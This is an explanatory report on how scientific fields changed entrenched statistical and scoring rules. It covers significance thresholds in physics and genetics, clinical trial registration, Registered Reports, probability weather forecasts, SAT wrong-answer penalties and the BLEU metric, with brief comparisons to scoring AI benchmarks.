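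The rule took much longer to develop than Symmetry's *new discovery or just another bump* suggests, which presents it as following directly from this test. *Shifting Standards*, by the historian Allan Franklin, describes a field that had no standard in the early 1960s and then moved to three, four and finally five sigma. According to *On the Five Sigma Standard in Particle Physics* (Staley, 2013), which draws on Franklin's work, the convention began to take hold in the mid-1990s with the discovery of the top quark. One team at Fermilab, an American laboratory, had a result of 2.8 sigma and deliberately claimed only "evidence" for the particle. That team and a rival claimed an "observation" later, when both had reached five sigma. Journals came to enforce the distinction. By 2013 they were very reluctant to let authors write "discovery" for anything weaker than five sigma, according to *Discovering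 the Significance of 5 sigma* (Lyons, 2013).

The caution has proved justified. In 2015 ATLAS and CMS, the two large general-purpose detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, both recorded an excess of events at the same energy, with significances of 3.9 and 3.4 sigma according to *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019). Even the weaker excess had a p-value about 150 times smaller than 0.05, but both disappeared when more data came in.

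However, five sigma protects only against chance. Staley mentions a 2004 claim, at 6.2 sigma, that a particle made of five quarks had been found, which physicists later judged to be an error. Lyons warns that if a team underestimates the possible error in its instruments by half, an ordinary 3-sigma fluctuation can look like 6 sigma.

The stricter threshold also hasn't stopped physicists from treating a threshold as a verdict. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, complains that many of them don't know the original reason for the rule and that some apply it without much thought. Lyons finds it unreasonable to call a 5.1 sigma result a discovery but not a 4.9 sigma result, and hopes a more flexible standard will replace the rule.

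### How genetics came to 5 × 10⁻⁸

A genome-wide association study compares people with and without a disease at millions of places in their DNA. Before these studies, geneticists had already learned how badly a loose threshold can fail. In the 1990s they usually tested a few genes that seemed likely to matter, and reported associations at ordinary levels of significance. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn et al., 2002) found that of 166 associations studied at least three times, only six had replicated consistently.

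Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas had worked out the stricter threshold in 1996, in *The Future of Genetic Studies of Complex Human Diseases*, before anyone could afford to scan a whole genome. They assumed a full scan would involve a million tests. At a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about 50,000 false associations, and at 0.005 about 5,000. To keep the chance of even one false association at about 5%, they divided 0.05 by a million, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁸.

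The assumed figure of a million tests proved about right. People tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so tests of nearby variants partly repeat one another. Geneticists later estimated that testing all the common variants in people of European ancestry amounts to about a million independent tests. Researchers took a few years to settle on the matching threshold. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, which published one of the first large scans in 2007, used a threshold ten times looser than the eventual standard.

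### What physicists and geneticists had

Both fields could estimate, at least roughly, how many chances they were giving a false positive, and a rough estimate was enough. Rosenfeld thought a plot might have 100 misleading places instead of 10, and even then five sigma would let through only about one false bump every two years. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) points out that physicists still don't agree on how much of a laboratory's work to count, and that five sigma is strict enough to cover the difference. By contrast, a psychologist who reads a paper usually has no idea how many analyses its authors tried. Benjamin and colleagues had good reasons for a stricter threshold, but those reasons would have supported 0.003 nearly as well as 0.005.

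Large collaborations made the thresholds practical. A study needs about five times as many participants to keep 80% power at 5 × 10⁻⁸ as at 0.05, and geneticists got them by pooling samples across many institutions. Physicists could usually keep an experiment running. Doubling the data turns a real 4-sigma effect into one of about 5.7 sigma, so a strict threshold mostly delays their results. A psychologist with 60 volunteers and no money to recruit more can't reach a stricter threshold by waiting. The coordination problem is also easier to solve when a field has only a few large groups.

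Failures to replicate were visible in both physics and genetics, but they can't have been enough on their own to establish stricter thresholds, because psychology had a very public replication crisis from about 2011 and still usually uses 0.05. Physics and genetics are also only two cases, and people cite them because their stricter thresholds held. Other fields may have had the same advantages without changing their thresholds.

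AI evaluation shares some of these advantages, since a few companies dominate it and running a model on more questions is cheap. Physicists and geneticists were limiting the number of false discoveries, which they could all count, and they agreed on roughly how many were too many. AI developers can count wrong answers just as easily, but they have no comparable agreement on how heavily to penalize them.

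### Did the critics lack an agreed substitute?

A common explanation for the stalemate, which has considerable merit, is that critics of significance testing agreed on the fault but not on what should replace it. Fisher remarks in his editorial that the ASA's leading statisticians offer plenty of "don'ts" but fewer "do's". Patra and Jha list alternatives that researchers developed or promoted over the decade, including Bayes factors, equivalence tests (which check whether an effect is too small to matter) and e-values (which stay valid however often a researcher checks the data).

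These tools suit different questions, so there may be no single replacement for the p-value. Patra and Jha use the example of a school district trying out a reading app. The district may want to know how large the gain is, whether there is any gain, whether it is too small to matter, or whether to buy the app, and each question needs its own method. The p-value became universal partly because researchers used it for all of them.

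Division also makes coordination harder. Suppose 60% of a field gives up the old metric, but the defectors split equally among three new metrics. With the illustrative values of the coordination model, each new metric is worth 0.8 to its users and the old one is worth 1.2, so the defectors have a reason to go back. If they had all chosen the same new metric, it would have been worth 2.4.

Agreement on a single alternative may have helped wildlife science move away from significance tests. Fisher writes that after Douglas Johnson criticized the tests in a 1999 paper, researchers in the field generally switched to comparing several models of the same data and ranking them by how well they fit, with a penalty for complexity. But he gives no figures, and significance testing remains common in ecology more broadly.

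But disagreement can't be the whole explanation. Medical reformers settled on confidence intervals in the 1980s, yet these still took decades to spread. The 0.005 threshold is a definite substitute and needs no new training, but it has not displaced 0.05 either.

The statements also had no means of enforcement. Signing the petition did not oblige anyone to change their papers, and authors faced no penalty for ignoring the ASA. *Nature*, which published the petition, said in an accompanying editorial that it had no plans at the time to change how it judged the statistics in submitted papers.

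## What changed when rules decided what could be published or funded?

Some reformers could refuse a paper, withhold a grant or impose a fine, unlike the statisticians who wrote the statements and petitions. Most of their rules dealt with selective reporting, not with p-values. Drug companies and academics often didn't publish a trial when the treatment failed, or measured several outcomes and reported only the one that had gone well. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a count of antidepressant trials in which 98% of the positive trials were published but only 48% of the negative ones.

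### Trials that journals refused to publish

A trial registry is a public database in which researchers describe a trial, including the main outcome they plan to measure, before they enrol patients. Anyone can see that the trial exists, even if nobody publishes its results, and can compare the planned outcome with the published one. The largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in the United States in 2000, but *Update on the clinical trial landscape* shows that researchers registered few trials in its first five years.

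The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors had only advised authors to report confidence intervals, but in September 2004 it announced that its member journals would not publish unregistered trials. The registry had to be free to search and run by a non-profit organisation, and at the time only ClinicalTrials.gov qualified, according to *The ICMJE and URM*. Trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 had to be registered before enrolling anyone, and older ones had until 13 September. Drug companies at first feared that registration would be a burden and stifle competition, as Bhatt (2008) recalls in *Registration of clinical trials*, but they soon complied.

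*Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* describes a "massive increase" in trial registration that made it the norm. It also cites a 2009 study in which 28% of the trials in ten leading medical journals were still unregistered, even though those journals could reject papers more easily than most and an editor can look up a registration number in a minute.

Many researchers registered trials to meet the deadline, according to figures from a Japanese registry in *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*. Registrations peaked around September 2005, then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years. Some fall was inevitable, because the deadline had brought in a backlog of older trials all at once. In April 2007 registration also became a condition of applying for a major Japanese programme of health research grants, but monthly registrations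 did not begin to climb until June 2008, and they rose quickly only from April 2009. The grant condition may have had more effect than these figures suggest, because it covered only some researchers and they could also use other Japanese registries.

### A law with large fines that nobody collected

In 2007, the US Congress required sponsors to register clinical trials and post their results. Under the law and a later rule, sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of its primary completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. The law covers only certain trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices. Most of the 500,000 or more studies on ClinicalTrials.gov fall outside the law, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in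 informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

Companies complied fully in at least one group of trials. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* covers the trials behind new approvals of neuropsychiatric drugs by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, between 2005 and 2014.

| | Before the law applied | After |
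|---|---|---|
| Trials | 101 | 41 |
| Registered | 64% | 100% |
| Results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov | 10% | 100% |
| Trials without a positive result | 29 | 6 |
| Of these, unpublished | 10 | 0 |
| Of these, published with a misleading interpretation | 7 | 1 |

Six trials are too few to measure how much misleading publication declined, but the rise in posted results is far too large to be due to chance. *Reporting bias in clinical trials* cites a study that found a smaller improvement for heart disease and diabetes drugs, where the share of published trials that companies reported transparently rose from 84% to 97%.

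Universities did much worse where no law applied. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, the universities had 1,468 trials on the registry that had finished more than 395 days earlier and still had no results there, about 90% of the trials due. The tracking tool counted only four of the 1,468 as covered by the US law, but the true number was probably higher because a court ruling that February had extended the law to older trials. The universities may have published some of the missing results in journals, but World Health Organization guidance called for posting results in the registry.

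By 2022, US authorities had rarely acted against anyone for overdue trials, although *Reporting bias in clinical trials* put the fines that had built up at more than $5 billion. The maximum fine was $14,724 per study per day by 2025, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, or about $5.4 million a year for a single trial. At that rate, $5 billion corresponds to about 340,000 days of lateness across all overdue trials.

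Because the FDA did not publicly track compliance, researchers at Oxford did so themselves. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* lists overdue trials, ranks their sponsors, and compares the fines the government could have imposed with those it has claimed. In August 2022, government auditors concluded that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had not made sure its own trials complied. The NIH has since sent over 300 letters to institutions that hold its grants, and the FDA now posts its warning letters online. The FDA's most recent letters went to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026, as Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

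It is hard to say how much the tracker or the letters raised reporting. They affected all sponsors at about the same time, and according to the NIH, reporting had already grown after a stricter rule took effect in 2017. The neuropsychiatric trials reached 100% reporting before any of this, apparently without fines. Companies may have worried less about a possible fine than about breaking the FDA's rules while waiting for it to approve their drugs.

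Trial results posted in a registry don't always match the published paper. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared the two for late-stage trials that appeared in high-impact journals in 2016 and early 2017, and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the trials. Some of these discrepancies may be trivial, but editors and reviewers could have found them by checking the registry.

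### Why did large heart trials stop succeeding?

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) provide the best-known evidence that registration changed scientific conclusions, in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main result a trial sets out to measure. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all 25 later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

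Registration could have this effect because a large trial measures many outcomes. Unless researchers declare a primary outcome in advance, they can look at all of them and present the best one as what the trial was designed to test. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their researchers had been free to present those measures as primary outcomes, the share of successful trials might have been about the same as before 2000.

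Kaplan and Irvin consider several other explanations:

- **Tougher comparisons.** Later trials might have tested drugs against good existing treatments instead of placebos. But 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.
- **Less industry money.** Company funding would be expected to favour positive results, but 92% of the later trials had some industry support.
- **Unpublished failures.** Journals' preference for positive results would raise the success rate, not lower it, and researchers published most of these large trials anyway.
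- **Weaker drugs.** Fewer good new heart drugs were appearing, but nearly all the trials tested treatments that earlier studies had already examined.
- **Better ordinary care.** Patients in both arms of a trial now get better treatment, which leaves a new drug less to improve. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain part of the fall.
- **More control by the funder.** The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

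By a rough sorting, 16 of the 30 early trials in their list measured things like blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Such measures are easier to change than the number of deaths or heart attacks. But successes also fell among the trials that measured deaths, strokes, heart attacks and similar events, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

The dates are a bigger problem for the registration theory. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before 2000, so their researchers designed them before ClinicalTrials.gov existed. Thirteen were in print by the end of 2004, before the editors' rule took effect, and only one of those showed a benefit, so the 2005 rule can't have caused most of the fall. Registering partway through a trial could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but so could closer supervision by the institute.

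Kaplan and Irvin say that their study can't establish a cause. It is good evidence that researchers changed how they ran or reported these trials, but only weak evidence of how much registration contributed to that change.

### Accepting a paper before the results exist

Registration makes it harder to hide a disappointing result, but journals can still prefer exciting ones. A Registered Report removes that preference by moving the decision to publish. The Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* sets out the procedure:

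1. Before collecting data, the researchers send the journal an introduction, their methods and a plan of analysis.
2. Reviewers judge the question and the methods, and can ask for changes while changes are still possible. A study that uses significance tests must have at least 90% power.
3. If the plan is good enough, the journal gives "in-principle acceptance", a commitment to publish whatever the study finds.
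4. The researchers carry out the study.
5. They send back the full paper, with any analyses they thought of later in a separate section.
6. Reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan. Editors can reject the paper for departing from it, for failing quality checks that the plan specified, or for unclear reporting, but not for its results.

At step 4 a researcher has nothing to gain from turning a null result into a significant one, because the paper will be published either way. The effect on careers could be large. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, the careless lab publishes about two and a half times as many papers as the careful one. If journals published every study regardless of its result, the careless lab would publish only 22% more, entirely because it works faster. The review of methods at step 2 might reduce that lead further.

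Trial registration does less than this. Registries mostly don't review the plan, and no journal promises to publish the results. The Center for Open Science cites a finding that only one in three reviewers of clinical research compares the registered plan with the finished paper. Preregistration in psychology has similar weaknesses. Researchers often write vague plans or depart from them. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, concludes that preregistration has not solved these problems as well as reformers had hoped.

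A 2021 study of psychology by Anne Scheel and colleagues, which O'Mahony summarises, compared Registered Reports with ordinary articles. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of ordinary articles and 44% of Registered Reports.

The Registered Reports and the ordinary articles differed in other ways, however. Scheel and colleagues found the ordinary articles by searching for variations on the phrase "test the hypothesis" and did not match them to the Registered Reports by topic or journal. Only three journals in the study supplied both kinds of paper. Journals that offer Registered Reports may have stricter policies in general. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, since it guarantees publication even if the hypothesis fails, and those who choose it may already be more careful.

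O'Mahony partly addressed this problem by matching each of 170 Registered Reports to two ordinary articles from the same journal and period, on topics as similar as possible. She also counted every hypothesis, not just the first. On average, 46% of the hypotheses in a Registered Report had full or partial support, against 78% in an ordinary article, a gap of 32 percentage points instead of 52. Matching can't rule out that researchers bring riskier ideas to Registered Reports, and the people who classified the results knew which kind of paper they were reading.

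Riskier ideas can't explain the whole difference, though. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary articles were true, and each were decided by a single test with the 90% power that Registered Reports require, only about 90% would find support, not 96%. Real studies in psychology have usually had much lower power, and some of their hypotheses must be false. So failures were being left out of the ordinary literature or reworked, whatever the reasons for the low figure in Registered Reports.

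Few researchers use registered reports, and only a tiny share of journals offer them. *Registered report adoption in academic journals* counted 278 that offered them as a regular option in July 2023, and the Center for Open Science now lists more than 300, including *Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, the journal that banned p-values. Of the psychology articles that Böschen examined, only 82 (0.14%) mentioned the format or a registered study in the title or abstract. *PLOS One*, one of the world's largest journals, introduced the format in 2020 but had published only 62 completed reports by August 2026, according to *Supporting open science practices at multidisciplinary scale* (Soper, Cadwallader and Hrynaszkiewicz, 2026).

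*Nature* began offering Registered Reports in 2023, in cognitive neuroscience and the behavioural and social sciences. In June 2026, shortly after publishing its first completed one, it opened the format to every discipline it covers (*Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines*, 2026). The journal's prestige may attract more authors, but the format remains optional. A researcher who expects a clean, significant result can still submit an ordinary paper and avoid a review that takes about nine weeks, plus revisions, before data collection can start.

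A funder could make the option more attractive. In a few partnerships, including one between Cancer Research UK and the journal *Nicotine & Tobacco Research*, the funder and the journal review a proposal together. The best proposals get funding and a promise of publication at the same time.

### Sharing data

Since 2014, *PLOS One* has required authors in all fields to share their data. They can put the data in a public repository, which keeps it in a form others can find and reuse, or just attach files to the article. Soper and colleagues, who all work for the publisher, report how the journal's authors have complied.

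| Where authors shared data | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| In a repository | 18.4% | 28.5% |
| In files attached to the article | 63.9% | 51.2% |

Soper and colleagues present the rise in the first row as steady progress, and repositories are the better place for data. But if each paper appears in only one row, authors were moving their data to better places while the total share of papers with public data fell slightly, from 82% to 80%. Some of the remaining fifth may have good reasons for not sharing data, such as patients' privacy. The figures start four years after the rule, so they can't show its initial effect.

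The journal has made it easy for authors to post preprints, versions of a paper that appear before peer review, but does not require them. Preprint rates rose until 2021 and have since been flat or falling. Part of the reason is that authors based in China, who post fewer preprints, now write more of the journal's papers.

### The campaign against the journal impact factor

The journal impact factor is also an entrenched metric. It is the average number of citations that a journal's articles from the previous two years receive in a given year. Librarians can use it to compare journals, but hiring and grant committees have also used it to judge individual researchers. It is poorly suited to that because a few heavily cited articles can raise a journal's average above what most of its articles receive.

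In 2012 a group of journal editors and publishers drew up the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which asks institutions not to use the impact factor in decisions about hiring, promotion or funding. The European-led Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) followed in 2022 with an agreement whose signatories commit to rely mainly on expert judgement and to stop using the impact factor inappropriately.

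Many institutions have signed one or both, but a signature doesn't show that a committee chose anyone differently. To find out, researchers would need to compare signatories' hiring and funding decisions before and after signing with those of similar institutions that did not sign, and good evidence of that kind is hard to find.

O'Mahony cites a 2010 *Nature* survey indicating that metrics influenced hiring less than researchers believed. If so, researchers would still chase the impact factor even if their university gave it up entirely, because they would expect their next employer to look at it. The campaigners would have to change what candidates believe about committees as well as what committees do.

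Even a completely successful reform would leave other rewards for positive results in place. In O'Mahony's sample, articles with more positive findings attracted more citations, including among Registered Reports. A journal's impact factor, however, had no statistically significant relationship with how often its articles supported their hypotheses.

### Who could refuse, and who checked

| Reform | Who could refuse or punish | What they had to check | Cost of not complying |
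|---|---|---|---|
| Editors' registration rule | Member journals, by rejecting the paper | Whether the trial had a registration, and its date | Losing access to leading journals |
| US trial law | The FDA, by fining the sponsor | Whether the results were posted on time | Up to $14,724 a day, but rarely collected |
| Registered Reports | The journal, by rejecting the plan or a paper that departs from it | The whole plan, then the whole paper | Returning to the ordinary route |
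| *PLOS One*'s data rule | The journal, by rejecting the paper | Whether the data are available | Publishing elsewhere |
| San Francisco declaration and CoARA | No outside body with power over hiring or grants | How committees reach decisions | Little beyond reputation |

The editors changed the most behaviour with the least effort. They could check for a registration in a minute, and a researcher who had spent years on an unregistered trial could not go back and register it before the first patient enrolled. The leading journals also shared a deadline, so authors could not avoid it by switching from one to another, a coordination problem that psychology editors acting alone had failed to solve.

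Checking what a registration contained took longer, and editors did much less of it, as the discrepancies found by Talebi and colleagues show. Registered Reports require this slower check, which probably helps explain why their results are better and why there are few of them. An AI conference that asked for preregistered evaluations or completed checklists would have to decide how much of this checking its reviewers could do.

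The chance of facing a penalty seems to matter more than its size. A fine of $14,724 a day costs a sponsor nothing if the FDA never imposes it, while an editor can reject a paper immediately. Whoever enforces a rule must also be able to refuse work without losing much by it. O'Mahony found few differences in citation rates between Registered Reports and ordinary articles, which may reassure journals worried that accepting papers before their results are known would fill their pages with null findings that nobody cites.

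## Which fields have replaced a scoring rule, and how?

Trial registries changed what researchers had to disclose, and Registered Reports changed when editors decided whether to publish a paper, but neither changed how researchers scored results. Weather forecasters, exam boards and machine translation researchers have all argued about scoring. American forecasters adopted and kept a score that rewards them for stating their uncertainty honestly. The College Board, which runs the SAT university entrance exam, deducted points for wrong answers for decades and then stopped. Translation researchers kept using a score long after their own tests had shown that others were better.

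### From "rain" to "a 30% chance of rain"

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, proposed that forecasters attach a number to each prediction to show how much they trusted it. In *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976), a review of research on stated probabilities, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips credit him with one of the first such proposals.

Forecasters also needed a fair way to score such numbers. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing scoring systems tempted forecasters into "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score best than to work out the weather. He wanted a score that would never give forecasters a reason to say something they didn't believe, so he proposed the squared-error score now named after him.

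Brier's example has ten forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice those from the formula used earlier in this reference. The first row is calculated from his formula, and the other rows are his own figures.

| Forecast | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| "No rain" every time, with certainty | 0.60 |
| 20% chance of rain every time | 0.44 |
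| 30% chance of rain every time | 0.42 |
| The actual forecasts, which varied | 0.19 |

If we count only whether each forecast was on the correct side of 50%, the first three rows tie at 70%. Brier's score separates them. Among forecasts that give the same probability every day, the one that matches the true frequency of rain scores best. A forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones scores much better still.

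A research group at the US Weather Bureau tried the score for several months on rain forecasts for six-hour periods. Some forecasters objected. Brier thought most of them had misunderstood the method or were disillusioned by how rarely they could predict rain with confidence. The disillusionment was justified, because in a series of 85 forecasts, it rained only about half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more.

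Probability forecasts reached the public gradually. According to *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975), a private company, the Travelers Weather Service, began issuing them in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955. Government forecasters followed in Los Angeles in 1956 and San Francisco in 1957, and the whole country had them from 1965, 15 years after Brier's paper.

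Murphy and Winkler (1973) recall in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* that both forecasters and the public resisted probabilities at first, but thought that both groups had since come to accept them. Almost a decade after the reform began, public forecasts still gave probabilities only for rain, not for temperature or anything else.

### What made honest probabilities pay

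Forecasters find out quickly whether it rained. It counts as rain if the official gauge collects at least 0.01 inch of water in the forecast period, so nobody has to write an answer key that might contain mistakes.

But one outcome is very weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate. Sangster and Manker (1986), in *Some Proposals for Modifying the Probability of Precipitation Program*, point out that a 40% forecast is "both right and wrong" whether or not it rains. Even if a forecaster's 40% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the share followed by rain will typically differ from 40% by about 15 percentage points over ten forecasts, about 5 over 100, and about 1.5 over 1,000. Someone who forecasts every working day can collect enough cases to learn from, unlike a doctor who sees a rare disease twice a year.

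Sangster and Manker, who worked for the Weather Service, describe the routine reports, which showed how often it had rained after each stated probability. A forecaster who saw that it had rained after half of the "30%" forecasts, for example, could raise the next ones. The reports also gave Brier scores for the public forecasts and for the computer guidance that forecasters received beforehand. Comparing the two scores showed whether human judgement improved on the guidance.

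The government service was also by far the largest employer of public forecasters, so it could introduce probabilities in all its offices under one rule. No journal editor has had that much control over a field. The single rule removed most of the coordination problem that keeps p-values in use, because a forecaster who said "30%" didn't have to compete for a job against colleagues who still said "no rain" and looked more decisive.

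But even a proper scoring rule can't stop forecasters from also caring about their audience. *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) reports a 1972 survey of Weather Service forecasters that received 689 replies, a response rate of 68%. About half of the respondents were influenced by how they thought the public would understand the probabilities. Some moved their numbers towards a plain yes or no, and others towards the usual frequency of rain for the place and season.

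### How well calibrated did forecasters become?

Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded in 1976 that weather forecasters were "quite well calibrated", while most other people were overconfident. When people in experiments gave a range they were 98% sure contained an unknown quantity, the true value fell outside it 20% to 50% of the time instead of 2%. Murphy and Winkler reported in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities, including for temperature, which they did not usually forecast probabilistically.

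Lichtenstein and colleagues thought years of daily practice probably explained the forecasters' success, but called for more research to confirm it. An experiment in St. Louis supports their explanation. From November 1972 to March 1973, 14 forecasters made 771 sets of rain forecasts for the city and its surroundings. Each set included the usual forecast, which is the average chance of rain at any point in the area. Winkler and Murphy found these forecasts accurate and reliable.

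Each set also included a less familiar forecast, the chance of rain *somewhere* in the area. This can't be lower than the chance at any single point, and it is usually higher, because a shower can miss one gauge and hit another. Yet on 89% of occasions the forecasters gave the same number as their highest forecast for a single point, and on about 8% they gave a lower one. On average, their area forecasts were much too low.

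The same people were looking at the same weather, so a general talent for judging uncertainty can't explain the difference. They had years of feedback on one question and little or none on the other. Some may also have misunderstood what the forecasts meant. In the 1972 survey, only 40% of forecasters preferred the official definition of a rain probability, and 36% preferred to define it as the chance of rain somewhere in the area.

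A much larger check was less favourable to the Weather Service. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) analysed almost 13 million rain forecasts for 2008 to 2010 from the Weather Service and two companies, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather. Most of the probabilities that the Weather Service used failed the paper's test of calibration.

That is less serious than it sounds, because a service that says "40%" 10,000 times will fail the test if it is wrong by as little as 1.3 percentage points. Some of the error came from rounding to the nearest 10%, and Bickel and colleagues suggest that many of the middling forecasts would have been better about 5 points higher. The Weather Service's website also usually showed no number when the chance was below 20%, and Bickel and colleagues counted those blanks as 0%.

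The forecasts were still useful. In the cooler half of the year, the Weather Service's next-day forecasts had a Brier score 47% better than a forecaster would get by always stating the average frequency of rain. The Weather Channel's were 42% better. The forecast periods gave the Weather Service a small advantage in western states, but it also did better in the Northeast, where the periods matched.

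### A forecast that looked like ignorance

The Weather Channel had a policy of avoiding forecasts of 50%. According to Bickel and colleagues, the company believed that viewers would take "50%" to mean that the forecaster didn't know. It rained in only about 22% of the forecast periods, so "50%" would have meant that rain was more than twice as likely as usual. The company's longer-range forecasts clustered around 0% and 60% instead, which made them less accurate.

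An earlier study, Bickel and Kim's *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008), found a different fault. It compared about 169,000 of the company's forecasts with the weather at 42 places. When the company gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Forecasters edited a description such as "partly cloudy" rather than the probability itself, and Bickel and Kim suspect the software that then adjusted the probability to fit. It seems to have treated all chances below 30% as much the same.

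So the fault at 20% may have been an accident, but The Weather Channel chose the gap at 50% to look competent. AI companies are more like The Weather Channel than the Weather Service, because their customers may take "I don't know" as a sign of a weak model, and no single employer can make all the companies use the same score.

AI developers have one advantage over weather forecasters, who must wait to see whether their forecasts were right. A benchmark with thousands of questions can provide as much feedback in a day as a forecaster collects in years.

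### The quarter-point deduction

On its five-choice questions, the SAT used to give 1 point for a right answer, nothing for a blank and minus a quarter of a point for a wrong answer. A student who picked an answer at random could expect

1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0,

the same as for leaving the question blank. The deduction took away the profit from blind guessing, but it didn't ask students to be sure of their answers. In the terms used for AI tests, the error penalty was 1/4, so the confidence threshold was only 20%.

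Guessing therefore paid as soon as a student could rule anything out.

| Options ruled out | Chance of being right | Expected points from a guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

A nervous student who could rule out two options on each of 12 questions but left them all blank would score, on average, 2 points lower than a student with the same knowledge who guessed.

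The College Board stopped deducting points for wrong answers on its Advanced Placement exams in 2011 and on the SAT in 2016, when it also cut the SAT's answer options from five to four. It presented the SAT's new scoring as simpler and said students could now give their best answer to every question without risking points. The ACT, the SAT's main rival, had never penalized wrong answers.

In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2014) used practice questions from SAT subject tests to study who loses under such rules. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. When wrong answers lost a quarter point and the instructions presented the test as an SAT, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although they knew the material equally well and were just as confident. Differences in willingness to take risks explained less than half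 of the gap. People who skipped questions scored lower than others with the same knowledge.

Chile stopped deducting points for wrong answers on its national university entrance exam. *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores* (Coffman and Klinowski, 2020) found that the change greatly reduced the gender gap in skipped questions. It also narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among the strongest students.

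Some evidence favours keeping penalties. *Hit or Miss?* (Akyol, Key and Krishna, 2016) studied Turkey's university entrance exam, which also deducted points. It too found that women were more averse to risk, as were high-ability students of both sexes, but the effect on scores was small. It concluded that the deduction was worth keeping because it made scores measure students' knowledge more accurately.

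### Which objections apply to machines?

The fairness objection mostly doesn't apply to AI models. An exam is supposed to measure what a student knows, so it's unfair if the result also depends on the student's willingness to guess. But evaluators of AI models want to know how readily a model answers when it is unsure, because that affects the people who rely on it. A developer can retrain a model that is too cautious, and nobody has treated the model unfairly.

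Exam boards and AI reformers also have different reasons for penalizing wrong answers. Exam boards deducted points so that lucky guessers would not get credit for knowledge they didn't have. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, luck mostly averages out. AI reformers want penalties because a false answer can harm a user, whereas a student's wrong answer harms nobody else. The College Board's decision is therefore weak evidence against penalties for AI.

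Other objections do apply to AI benchmarks. Test-takers may not respond sensibly to the rule even when they know it. Some students skip questions they should answer, while the leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested answered many questions they should have skipped. A score with deductions is also harder to explain to schools and customers than the number of right answers. And an AI benchmark with penalties has to compete for attention with benchmarks that have none, just as the SAT competed with the ACT.

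### BLEU and its hundred rivals

Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002 as a cheap way to score machine translation. A program compares the machine's translation with one or more human translations, known as references. It calculates what share of the machine's single words also appear in a reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. BLEU is the geometric mean of these four shares, reduced if the translation is too short. With BLEU, researchers could test a new system overnight instead of paying people to read its output.

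Its weakness is that it measures word overlap rather than meaning. Suppose the reference is "The committee postponed the vote until Friday", and two systems each change one word.

| | "... delayed the vote until Friday" | "... postponed the vote until Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words that match | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Two-word sequences | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Three-word sequences | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
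| Four-word sequences | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| BLEU | 0.49 | 0.81 |

The translation with the wrong day scores far higher than the correct one, because a changed word in the middle of a sentence breaks more word sequences than one at the end. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole set of sentences, so many such accidents cancel out unless one system habitually chooses different words from the reference.

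*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006), an early critique of the metric, argued that a better BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. In a 2005 evaluation of translations into English, for example, the system that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU.

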